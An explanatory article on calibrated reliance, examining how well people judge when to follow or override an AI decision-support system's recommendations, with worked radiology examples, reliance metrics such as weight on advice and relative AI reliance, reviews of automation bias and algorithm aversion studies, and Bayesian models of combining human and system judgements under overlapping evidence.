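# Calibrated reliance: how well people judge when to follow an AI system's recommendation

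## How people decide with a system's recommendation

A decision-support system gives a recommendation, a score or a probability to a person who makes the final decision. Radiologists use such systems to read scans, judges to set bail, and companies to choose whom to hire. The person may follow the recommendation or override it. Research on calibrated reliance studies how well people choose between the two in each case.

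When a radiologist reads a mammogram as clear but an AI system flags one region as suspicious, she has to decide whether to follow the system. She may have information the system lacks, such as that the shadow in that region is a scar from an old operation. But its developers may have trained it on more mammograms than she will read in her career. Following a false flag would bring a healthy patient back for unnecessary tests, while dismissing a correct one would let a cancer keep growing.

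A radiologist who always or never follows a system's recommendations loses the benefit of combining their own judgement with the system's. Calibrated reliance means following a recommendation when the available information makes that the better choice, and otherwise keeping one's own judgement. Overreliance is following recommendations more than that information justifies, and underreliance is following them less. Many studies use a simpler measure, counting every accepted wrong recommendation as overreliance and every rejected correct one as underreliance. Researchers disagree about whether this is fair to someone who made a sensible decision that turned out wrong.

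### The three-step experiment

Most of the experimental evidence comes from the judge-advisor system, a design psychologists developed to study how people take advice from each other. The advisor offers an opinion, and the judge makes the decision. The judge gives an initial judgement, sees the advice, then gives a final judgement, and the experimenter compares the two judgements. To study decision support, researchers replace the human advisor with a computer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on reliance on AI advice. In 20 of them, participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

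Where the judgement is a number, the comparison yields a simple measure, the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds. A participant who first guessed 143 pounds and then changed her guess to 149 would have moved 6 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, giving it a weight of 30%. A weight of 0% means that she ignored the advice, and 100% that she adopted it. In earlier work that the paper summarises, people typically moved 30–35% of the way towards another person's advice. When the advisor was a single person picked at random, averaging their own estimate with the advice would generally have made them more accurate.

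If the participant's first guess had also been 163, the formula would have divided by zero. Reliance also can't be measured in yes-or-no decisions when the person and the system agree from the start, though this is easier to overlook. Suppose the radiologist reads 100 scans. She and the system initially agree on 85 and differ on 15, and she changes her answer to match the system's on 9 of those 15. Her final decisions agree with the system on 94 scans, but this overstates how much she deferred, because a colleague with the same first readings who never changed an answer would still agree on 85. The two radiologists can be compared only on the 15 disputed scans, where the first relied on the system 60% of the time and the second never did. The system may also have made them more confident about the other 85, but that cannot be seen in their decisions.

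Eight of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis reported how often people's final decisions matched the system's recommendation. That figure combines cases where people already agreed with the system and cases where they changed their minds to follow it. One scoring scheme, widely used since 2023, excludes cases where a person's first judgement matched the recommendation.

Having to commit to a first answer may change how people treat the recommendation that follows. The design also doesn't match a clinic where the system's mark appears on the screen together with the image and nobody records a first reading. Nearly all the participants in the reviewed experiments were novices, and about a third of the experiments simulated the AI system. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models'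 answers can be partly correct, which makes them hard to count as simply right or wrong advice.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whether the radiologist should accept the system's reading over her own depends on how likely each is to be right. She can judge this from her self-confidence, meaning the probability she would give that her own reading of this scan is right, and perhaps from a score that the system attaches to its flag.

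Calibration is the agreement between a person's stated confidence and their accuracy. When a person is perfectly calibrated, 75% of the judgements they hold with 75% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to tell correct judgements from wrong ones, so a person who discriminates well is more confident when right than when wrong. Psychologists also call this ability metacognitive sensitivity when it applies to confidence.

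Good calibration and good discrimination don't always occur together. If it rains on 50 days out of 100 and a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 50% every morning, she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts are useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 60% before each of the 50 wet days and 40% before each of the 50 dry ones. He discriminates perfectly, and a listener who took an umbrella on the 60% days would always have it when it rained, but he is badly calibrated because it rained on every one of those days. A third forecaster says 90% on 50 days, of which 45 are wet, and 10% on the other 50, of which 5 are wet. She does well on both measures, because it rains as often as she predicts and her forecasts separate most of the wet days from the dry ones.

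The radiologist needs her confidence both to match her accuracy on average and to vary with it from scan to scan. Suppose she is right on 80% of scans and reports 80% confidence on each one. She is perfectly calibrated, but when she and the system disagree on 15 scans, her confidence doesn't help her choose where to yield, because it is the same for all 15. Now suppose her confidence rises and falls with her accuracy but is always 15 points too high. She can tell which readings she is most likely to get wrong, but when she feels 85% sure and the system is 80% sure of the opposite, she will keep her own answer. Her true chance of being right is only 70%, so following a well-calibrated system would be the better choice.

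### Trust, reliance and two named tendencies

Trust is an attitude towards a system, whereas reliance is what a person does with its recommendation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, describes how one leads to the other. A person forms beliefs about the system from experience and hearsay. Those beliefs influence her trust, her trust influences whether she intends to rely on the system, and she acts on that intention if circumstances allow. Workload, time pressure, the effort of switching the system on and her confidence in doing the job herself also affect whether she intends to rely on it and whether she does. A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence of what a person will do when she and the system disagree.

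People's reliance on a system can differ widely from their stated trust in it, as Skitka found in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. These students estimated the aid's accuracy at about 81%, when it was actually 94%. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed it on an average of 3.92 of the six, and only one student never did. Workload is a plausible reason, since checking a gauge took attention away from steering, but the experiment did not isolate its effect.

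Researchers call this tendency automation bias. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues defined it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring, still quotes that definition. Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, as Skitka's students did, and errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system didn't flag it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students who flew without one missed 0.18. A radiologist would make an error of omission if she overlooked a tumour on a scan that the system had marked as clear. The term began in aviation, but the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which even very experienced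 radiologists showed the same tendency.

Over all 100 events, students who had the aid responded correctly to about 89, and those without it to about 84. People can therefore show automation bias and still do better with the system than without it.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term in *Algorithm Aversion* for the reluctance to use an algorithm's forecasts when a less accurate human forecaster is available. Both terms describe patterns without explaining them. Each pattern appears under some conditions but not others, and one person can show both in the same week.

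### From plant operators to forecasters

Research on reliance began with people who supervised machines. In the early 1990s John Lee and his doctoral supervisor, Neville Moray, studied when operators leave a process to automatic control and when they take it over by hand. They concluded that operators weigh their trust in the machine against their confidence in themselves. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, each of which they could switch off. He repeatedly asked them to rate their trust and their self-confidence. A model that combined these ratings with each operator's standing preference for manual or automatic control accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the controllers. Part of that figure comes from the standing preferences rather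 than from trust and self-confidence, but Lee found the same pattern in a further experiment with different faults.

Self-confidence could mislead operators as well as guide them. Lee and See describe an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens in which the automation reproduced each participant's own past performance. Although the two were equally skilled, participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation.

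In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its terms for two errors in using automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it. They traced much disuse to false alarms, which become common when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. If a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in one healthy hour out of a hundred, there will be about ten false alarms for each true one. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about ten times out of eleven but will miss the real fault.

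Lee and See then drew this work together to ask when reliance is appropriate. They describe people relying on automation both too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See argue that trust should match what the automation can do, which they call calibration. It should also rise and fall as that capability changes, which they call resolution and which corresponds to discrimination in forecasting. Finally, trust should be specific to the function in use and to present conditions, because an operator who places the same moderate trust in every controller in a plant may be right on average but wrong about each one.

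They also saw that distrust can persist after a system improves. An operator who switches off a pump controller no longer sees how it performs, so her trust may not recover when an engineer repairs it. The radiologist is better placed to notice an improvement, because she sees the system's recommendation whether or not she follows it. She also has to decide scan by scan, while the plant operator hands over control for a stretch of time.

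Psychologists had been comparing expert judgement with simple statistical formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas usually predicted better. A pooled analysis of 136 studies, cited by Dietvorst and colleagues, found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by about 10% on average. Yet people kept choosing the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies to find out why. In the first, 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done in their course. Some first saw 15 of a statistical model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. All of them then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students.

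Across the studies, people who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. However, participants had to make one choice for all ten forecasts, so they could not use the model's figure for one student and their own for the next. The result is therefore evidence about whether people adopt a system, but little evidence of how well they would judge when to follow its recommendations.

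Other psychologists soon found the reverse. The advice of 163 pounds in the photograph experiment was the average of 415 earlier guesses, and the true weight was 164. Because averaging is a very simple algorithm, Logg and colleagues could truthfully describe the advice as coming from an algorithm or from other people. Participants who read that it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 45%, compared with 30% among those who read that it came from other people. Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation and found it again in forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction. Other researchers whom they asked to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment expected aversion.

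The results on algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation conflict less than they appear to. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, participants who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human. Participants became averse to the model after seeing it make errors, although later papers often cite the work as proof of general distrust of algorithms. People's choices also depend on the alternative to the algorithm. Appreciation weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and people discount advice from other humans too. A radiologist who dismisses the system's flag may distrust machines, or she may be overconfident in her own reading and just as ready to dismiss a colleague's opinion. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with an experiment that offers her only a machine's advice.

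## What it means for reliance to be well calibrated

Researchers need a standard for how much a radiologist should rely on an AI system before they can say that she relies on it too much or too little. Some judge her by whether she accepts the system's correct recommendations and rejects its wrong ones. Others judge her by whether she chooses as a rational decision maker would with the same information. The same decision can meet one standard and fail the other.

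Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each read the same 100 difficult scans and answer yes or no to whether each shows cancer. Both are right on 58 scans, only the radiologist is right on 12, only the system is right on 22, and neither is right on 8. Alone, she would get 70 right and the system would get 80. They disagree on 34 scans, and because there are only two possible answers, one of them is right on each. They agree on the other 66, so the system's answer gives her no reason to change hers, even on the 8 where both are wrong. She can therefore get at most 92 right by choosing between her own answer and the system's.

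### Judging reliance by outcome

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned the outcome definition into a scoring scheme. It covers only the cases where a person's first judgement differs from the recommendation. When only the system is right, a person who switches to its answer has relied on it correctly, and one who keeps her own answer has underrelied. When only the person is right, keeping her answer is correct self-reliance, and switching is overreliance. Two ratios summarise these four outcomes:

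relative AI reliance = correct switches to the system ÷ cases where only the system was right

relative self-reliance = correct refusals ÷ cases where only the person was right

If the radiologist switches on 11 of the 22 scans where only the system is right, and keeps her answer on 6 of the 12 where only she is right, her AI reliance and self-reliance are both 50%. Neither ratio alone shows how well she judges when to switch, because a radiologist who accepts every recommendation scores 100% for AI reliance and 0% for self-reliance, and one who accepts none scores the reverse. If she accepts recommendations at random, the two ratios will add up to about 100% whatever share she accepts, so only a sum above 100% suggests that she can tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

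An older scoring method counts every final decision that matches a wrong recommendation as overreliance. By that measure, a radiologist who never changed an answer would have overrelied on 8 of the system's 20 wrong recommendations, because she had made the same 8 mistakes on her own. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases, arguing that it matters, ethically as well as statistically, whether a wrong recommendation led someone to give up a correct answer or she would have been wrong anyway.

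The researchers tested the ratios on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant classified 16 reviews, and after classifying each review, they saw the system's answer and could change their own. The system was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half. One group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the system. Participants without highlights switched in 29.6% of the cases where only the system was right, and kept their answer in 71.9% of the cases where only they were right. With highlights, the figures were 38.9% and 69.5%. The rise in correct switches was barely statistically significant, and the fall in correctly kept answers was not significant.

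The group that scored 71.9% switched about as often when the system was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right (29.6%), so its members seem to have been reluctant to switch at all. Schemmer and colleagues instead read the 71.9% as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but the group's two ratios add up to only 101.5%. The sum for the group with highlights is 108.3%, which suggests a modest ability to tell right advice from wrong.

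The reluctance may not have been a mistake either, though Schemmer and colleagues describe it as severe underreliance. Participants without highlights got 55.5% of the reviews right before they saw any advice, compared with 50% for the system, so when they disagreed with it, they were right more often than it was. Someone who couldn't tell good recommendations from bad would have done best to ignore them all.

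Schemmer and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to score 100% on both ratios, because some of a system's errors follow no pattern a person could detect. They call reliance appropriate when the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Neither group in the experiment did so by a statistically significant margin.

### Judging reliance by the information available

The radiologist and the system disagree on 34 scans, and the number of scans she gets right depends on what she can tell about those 34. The table compares six ways of handling them. The figures are averages where she accepts recommendations at random.

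| What she does when they disagree | Recommendations accepted | Scans right out of 100 | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never accepts | 0 | 70 | 0% | 100% |
| Accepts a random half | 17 | 75 | 50% | 50% |
| Accepts a random 80% | 27.2 | 78 | 80% | 20% |
| Always accepts | 34 | 80 | 100% | 0% |
| Accepts only when unsure of her own answer | 20 | 82 | 73% | 67% |
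| Accepts only when the system is right | 22 | 92 | 100% | 100% |

Accepting all of the recommendations gives a better result than accepting a random 80% of them, even though the 80% rate matches the system's accuracy and so may look well calibrated. The system is right on 22 of the 34 disputed scans, or 65%. If the radiologist knows nothing more about these scans, each random refusal lowers her chance of being right from 65% to 35%.

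To do better than the system, she needs a way to tell which of its recommendations are more likely to be wrong, and her own confidence may help. Suppose she feels unsure on 20 of the disputed scans, and the system is right on 16 of those. She feels sure on the other 14, and the system is right on 6. She should then accept the recommendation when she is unsure, because it has an 80% chance of being right, and keep her own answer when she is sure, because it has a 57% chance of being right. She gets 58 + 16 + 8 = 82 scans right.

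In doing so she accepts four wrong recommendations and rejects six correct ones, which count as four cases of overreliance and six of underreliance under the outcome definition. Yet in each of those ten cases she made the choice that was more likely to be right, and she knew nothing that set those scans apart from the rest. If she kept her own answer more often when unsure, to avoid the four wrong acceptances, she would lose four correct decisions for each one she gained.

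Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a definition on this reasoning in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They imagine a rational decision maker who sees the case, the person's first judgement and the system's recommendation. This decision maker knows how often the person and the system are right in cases that look like this one, and follows whichever has the higher expected payoff. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which the rational decision maker follows the system. A person overrelies by accepting the system's recommendation in a larger share of disagreements and underrelies by accepting it in a smaller share. If the information includes the radiologist's confidence, the appropriate level for the radiologist is 20 out of 34, or 59%.

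Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) had already drawn this distinction, calling the two kinds "outcome-graded" and "strategy-graded" reliance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adopts Guo and colleagues' rational decision maker, arguing that any definition must account for how little a person knows when deciding.

Because this definition uses payoffs, it can account for some errors being worse than others. Suppose the radiologist reads a scan as clear, the system flags it, and the flag has only a 30% chance of being right. If missing a cancer is five times as bad as recalling a healthy patient, keeping her answer has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, while following the flag has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. She should therefore follow the flag even though it is probably wrong. Under the outcome definition, seven in ten such decisions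 would count as overreliance.

### Accepting the wrong number and accepting the wrong ones

A person can lose accuracy by accepting too many or too few recommendations, or by accepting them in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues separate these two losses by calculating how well the rational decision maker would have done if she had to accept the same share of recommendations as the real person.

The radiologist who accepts a random 17 of the 34 gets 75 scans right. A rational decision maker limited to 17 acceptances would use them all on the 20 scans where the radiologist felt unsure, and on average 13.6 of them would be right. The decision maker would keep the radiologist's answer on the other 3 unsure scans, where it would be right on an average of 0.6, and on the 14 sure scans, where it would be right on 8. Adding the 58 scans that both the radiologist and the AI got right from the start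 gives an average of 80.2 scans right.

With no limit, the rational decision maker would get 82. The radiologist therefore loses 82 − 80.2 = 1.8 scans by accepting too few recommendations, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. She loses another 80.2 − 75 = 5.2 scans by accepting them in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss.

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the person and the system could add. The best strategy that ignores individual cases is to follow the system every time, which gets 80. The rational decision maker gets 82, so the combination can add at most 2 scans. Dividing by 2 gives a reliance loss of 0.9 and a discrimination loss of 2.6. Her total loss is three and a half times the most the combination could add, so she ends up 5 scans below the system alone.

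This radiologist would gain more from learning when to accept recommendations than from accepting more of them. Persuading her to trust the system more, so that she accepts a random 20 recommendations instead of 17, would gain her less than one scan. She would recover most of the 7 scans she loses by learning to accept recommendations when she is unsure, even if she still accepted only 17.

Counting errors by outcome can even suggest a remedy that lowers accuracy. Imagine a radiologist whose confidence is unrelated to which disputed scans she has right, and who accepts the system's recommendation on a random 80% of them. She gets 78 scans right, fewer than the system, and would do better if she never overrode it. But on average she accepts 9.6 wrong recommendations and rejects only 4.4 correct ones. A researcher who counted these errors would conclude that she mainly over-relied on the system,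 and might train her to be more sceptical. Guo and colleagues point to published studies in which people did worse than the system alone, yet seemed to lose most by accepting its errors.

They also reanalysed three earlier experiments. In the first, Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from a law school admission test and an AI system about as accurate as they were. People using the system did better than either people or the system alone. Adding explanations brought no further improvement, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people accepted more recommendations than the rational decision maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from accepting recommendations on the wrong questions.

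In the second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a system that was much better at it than they were. Even the rational decision maker would have gained little from consulting the people's own judgements, so the experiment had little chance of showing that a person and a system can do better together than either can alone. In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who committed to a prediction before seeing the system's recommendation came closer to the appropriate level of reliance than those who saw it from the start, but they were slightly worse at telling the cases apart. This supports the suspicion that the three-step design changes the behaviour it is meant to measure.

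These reanalyses depend on an estimate of what the rational decision maker could have known. That estimate requires many similar cases, but every hotel review is different. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues treated each case as its own category, which in effect lets the rational decision maker know the right answer in advance. Applied to the radiologist, the same method would raise the benchmark from 82 to 92, and her four unlucky acceptances would count against her again. The discrimination loss of the radiologist who accepts a random 17 would rise from 5.2 scans to 12. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives the rational decision maker less information, and report that their conclusions held.

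### What an acceptance rate can show

Many studies report how often people accept a system's recommendations, but people with the same acceptance rate can differ greatly in accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a system that is right 66.7% of the time and a person who accepts 66.7% of its recommendations. In the paper's pilot study, each participant decided on 12 loan applications, and the system was right on 8. Someone who accepted exactly those 8 recommendations and overrode the other 4 would get all 12 right. Someone who accepted the 4 wrong recommendations and 4 of the correct ones, and overrode the rest, would get only 4 right, with the same acceptance rate of 66.7%.

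Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out the range for any yes-or-no task in which the system does better than chance. Their result comes down to two formulas, in which the vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped:

lowest possible accuracy = |acceptance rate + system accuracy − 100%|

highest possible accuracy = 100% − |acceptance rate − system accuracy|

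A person who accepts recommendations at random is right when she accepts a correct one or overrides a wrong one. In the loan example, if she accepts 66.7% of recommendations at random, she will be right on average 0.667 × 0.667 + 0.333 × 0.333, or about 56%, of the time. This is well below the 66.7% she would get by accepting everything.

An extreme acceptance rate is somewhat informative. If a system is 90% accurate, a person must agree with it in more than 80% of cases to be more accurate than it is, because otherwise she overrides too many correct recommendations. Between the extremes, the rate can mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues describe two hypothetical explanations for the recommendations of a system that is right 70% of the time. Without an explanation, people accept half of the recommendations at random and are right 50% of the time. Each explanation raises their accuracy to 60%.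 With one, people accept only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With the other, they accept 90%, and every override is a mistake. The two explanations would look equally good in a study that reported only accuracy.

In these formulas, acceptance includes cases where the person agreed with the system from the start. The radiologist who accepts a random 17 of 34 disputed recommendations therefore matches the system on 83 of the 100 scans. Accepting a random 83% of all recommendations would give about 70 correct answers, but she gets 75 because she overrides the system only where her own reading differs, and that difference is some evidence that the system is wrong. Measured over all 100 scans, she appears to have some ability to tell the system's correct answers from its wrong ones, even though she chose at random among the 34 disagreements and showed no such ability there.

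*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how a higher acceptance rate can be mistaken for better judgement. In its experiment, 240 people assessed used-car prices with a system that was right 75% of the time. The system combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications, and some participants saw these two assessments as well as the overall recommendation. Seeing them raised the share of cases in which participants accepted a correct recommendation or overrode a wrong one from 61.8% to 66.9%, a difference just short of statistical significance. But participants had simply become more willing to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. Accepting every recommendation would have raised that share to 75%, and accepting another 10% of recommendations at random would have added 5 percentage points, which is about the size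 of the improvement.

The effect appeared only when the system's two assessments agreed. Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that the system was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed.

### The case for each definition

The used-car experiment shows a weakness in the information definition: a person can fall short of its benchmark without reasoning badly. A rational decision maker who knew how the researchers had chosen the cars would have ignored the agreement between the two assessments. The participants did not know how the cars were chosen, and agreement between two sources is normally a sensible reason for confidence. Guo and colleagues' rational decision maker also knows how often each signal goes with a correct answer, whereas real people have to learn this, often with little feedback.

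Researchers also have to know what information the person had. If the radiologist knows that a shadow is an old scar and nobody recorded it, researchers who base their benchmark on the recorded information will count her correct override as luck or even as an error. The framework covers only choices between two answers, not numerical estimates, where a person can settle anywhere between her own figure and the system's. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a high discrimination loss doesn't show whether a person misjudged the system or herself.

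To apply the outcome definition, a researcher needs to know only the person's first judgement, the AI's recommendation, the final decision and the right answer, not what the person could have known. This is enough to compare two designs in an experiment, because bad luck will affect both groups about equally if they see the same cases. The definition also keeps attention on patients or defendants, who suffer from a wrong decision however reasonable it was.

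The two definitions agree when a person can check the recommendation for herself. Fok and Weld give the example of a system that says a maze has a way through and highlights the path. Anyone can trace the path, so a person who accepts one that runs through a wall has made a mistake by either definition. People can't check recommendations this way in most of the tasks that researchers study, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. In these tasks, even someone who makes the best possible use of what she knows will accept some wrong recommendations, and only the information definition can distinguish her from someone who accepts them carelessly. That makes it the better definition of calibrated reliance, even though the outcome ratios are easier to measure.

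### What current studies measure

In practice, nearly all studies score by outcome. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in 2026, ten used the older scoring, which ignores the first judgement, and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' scheme. The other two used measures of a system's influence that Cabitza and colleagues had tested on clinicians. Sixteen of the experiments reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. The review does not list Guo and colleagues' two losses among its measures. The newer *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people respond to a system with systematic errors, also uses the four outcomes. Other studies report how often people switch to the system's answer, or how much weight they give its advice. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that such figures describe how much people rely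 on a system but don't show whether they should have relied on it.

The schemes also use terms differently, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) shows by comparing them. When a person replaces their own wrong answer with the system's correct one, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, while Cabitza and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance".

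The same decisions can produce different overreliance rates, depending on the formula. The radiologist who accepts recommendations only when she is unsure gives up a correct answer on 4 scans. Dividing by the 12 scans where only she was right gives an overreliance rate of 33%. Raees and Papangelis divide by all 34 disagreements, which gives 12%. The older scoring adds the 8 scans on which she and the system made the same mistake and divides by the system's 20 wrong recommendations, which gives 60%. Readers comparing overreliance rates from different studies need to check what each one divides by.

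Most of this evidence comes from invented tasks. A second review, *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?* (Raees, Khan and colleagues, 2026), found that the field's research largely fails to reproduce realistic decisions. One obstacle is that both definitions require a known right answer. Researchers running an experiment know which hotel reviews are fake, but a lender who turns down an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid the loan, and a judge who detains a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released.

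## How much weight a recommendation deserves

To decide whether to follow a recommendation, a person has to combine her own confidence with the system's. Probability theory gives an exact rule for the simplest case, in which both judgements are calibrated and rest on separate evidence. In most real cases the two judgements share some evidence, and correcting for the overlap can reverse the decision.

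### Adding up separate evidence

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be A or B. A person is 70% sure of A, and a system gives B a probability of 80%. Both are calibrated, and their judgments are related only because both tend towards the truth.

Suppose a person feels 70% sure of A in each of 1,000 cases, and A is right in 700 of them and B in 300. The system gives B an 80% chance only when it has evidence that is four times as likely to appear when B is right as when A is right. If such evidence appears in 40% of B cases and 10% of A cases, it will appear in 120 of the 300 B cases and 70 of the 700 A cases. B is right in 120 of these 190 cases, or 63%, so she should follow the system. If she had been 90% sure of A, the evidence would appear in 90 A cases and 40 B cases. A would then have a 69% chance of being right, and she should keep her answer.

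Logarithms turn this counting into addition:

log-odds = ln(probability of A ÷ probability of B)

combined log-odds = person's log-odds + system's log-odds

In log-odds, a positive number favours A, a negative one favours B, and zero means 50%. A person who is 70% sure of A has log-odds of +0.85, and the system's 80% for B is −1.39. The sum is −0.54, or 63% for B. If the person is instead 90% sure of A, their log-odds rise to +2.20 and the sum is +0.81, or 69% for A. When the person and the system favour the same option, both numbers have the same sign, so the sum is further from zero than either. If both were 80% sure of A, the combined probability would be 94%.

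When the person and the system disagree, the sum takes the sign of the larger number, so if both kinds of error are equally bad, the rule is to follow whichever is more confident. This works only if both confidences are calibrated, because otherwise the more confident side may not be more likely to be right. If the system gives a recommendation without a probability, the person has to rely on its record on similar cases.

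When A and B are not equally common, the log-odds of the base rate must be subtracted once from the total, because each judgement already includes the base rate and adding them counts it twice. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a doctor and a system each put one patient's chance at 30%. Both have found evidence that raises the chance from 10%, and if their evidence is separate, the combined probability is 62%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a rare disease for which neither the doctor nor the system could ever be confident enough alone to start treatment. In such a case, the system can be far more useful to the doctor than its accuracy suggests.

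### When the evidence overlaps

A radiologist and an AI system that read the same X-ray rely on the same evidence, so a shadow that misleads one may well mislead the other. Treating their judgements as independent is called correlation neglect. Economists documented it in how people handle news and financial information before anyone studied it in decision support.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, worked out how much overlap should change the weights. In their model, the person and the AI system each form a judgement by adding up many small pieces of evidence, or cues. Capability is the total evidence each one has, and it determines how often each is right on its own. A capability of 1 corresponds to 76% accuracy, and 1.5 to 81%. Overlap is the share of the system's cues that the person already holds.

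Two further quantities describe the person's behaviour. Awareness runs from 0, if she ignores the overlap completely, to 1, if she allows for it correctly. Trust weight is the multiplier she applies to the system's evidence, so 1 means no discount and 0.5 means she halves the system's influence. Kong and colleagues call this multiplier trust, but "trust weight" is a safer name because it describes what she does rather than her attitude.

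She multiplies each side's log-odds by a weight before adding them:

weight on own judgement = (H − S × a × o) ÷ (H − S × a² × o²)

weight on system's judgement = t × H × (1 − a × o) ÷ (H − S × a² × o²)

Here H is the person's capability, S is the system's capability, o is the overlap, a is her awareness, and t is her trust weight. With no overlap and a trust weight of 1, both weights equal 1, so the log-odds are simply added.

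Now suppose the person has a capability of 1 and the system 1.5, with an overlap of 0.6. If she is fully aware and applies no discount, her own judgement gets a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.22, and the system's gets 0.4 ÷ 0.46, or about 0.87. When she is 90% sure of A and the system gives B 80%, the weighted log-odds are +0.48 and −1.21. B now has a 67% chance of being right, so she should switch to it, although with separate evidence she should have kept A. Here she should keep A only if she is more than 99.6% sure of it.

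To see why, suppose she has 10 cues and the system has 15, including 9 of hers. The system used nearly everything that made her confident in A and still recommended B, so its other six cues must point strongly towards B. She has only one cue the system lacks to set against them.

If the person and the system are equally capable, overlap shrinks both weights to 1 ÷ (1 + overlap), and the more confident one is still the one to follow. But their agreement adds less confidence. Two judgements of 80% for A combine to 94% when the evidence is separate, to 85% when the overlap is 0.6, and to 80% when the evidence is identical.

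### How a recommendation can lower accuracy

A person who used the correct weights would never become less accurate by seeing a recommendation, because she could always give it no weight. Seeing one can reduce the accuracy of someone who neglects overlap. Amin and colleagues, who include all of the later paper's researchers, express the benefit of a system as the value of what it adds to the person's knowledge, minus a penalty for misusing it. If the penalty exceeds that value, the person would decide better without the system.

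Kong and colleagues calculated when each side does best if the person completely ignores overlap. The table applies their formulas to three examples. In each example, the person has a capability of 1, so she is right 76.0% of the time on her own.

| Overlap | System's capability | System alone | Together, trust weight 1 | Together, trust weight 0.5 | Together, correct weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
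| 0.3 | 2.0 | 84.1% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 65.1% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 76.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 80.7% | 80.3% | 79.4% | 80.8% |

With an overlap of 0.3, the system adds so much new evidence that double-counting the shared evidence does little harm. The person and the system together do better than either alone, as long as the person gives the system's recommendation its full weight.

With an overlap of 0.9 and a weak system, she does best alone. She already has nearly all of the system's cues and counts those twice, so a misleading cue among them pushes her twice in the wrong direction. Raising the system's capability from 0.1 to 0.3 lifts its own accuracy from 59% to 65% but lowers hers from 75.4% to 75.1%, because the stronger signal gives her more evidence to double-count. At a trust weight of 1, the system harms her until its capability reaches (2 × overlap − 1) times her own,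 or 0.8 times her own in this example, and it never harms her if the overlap is below one half.

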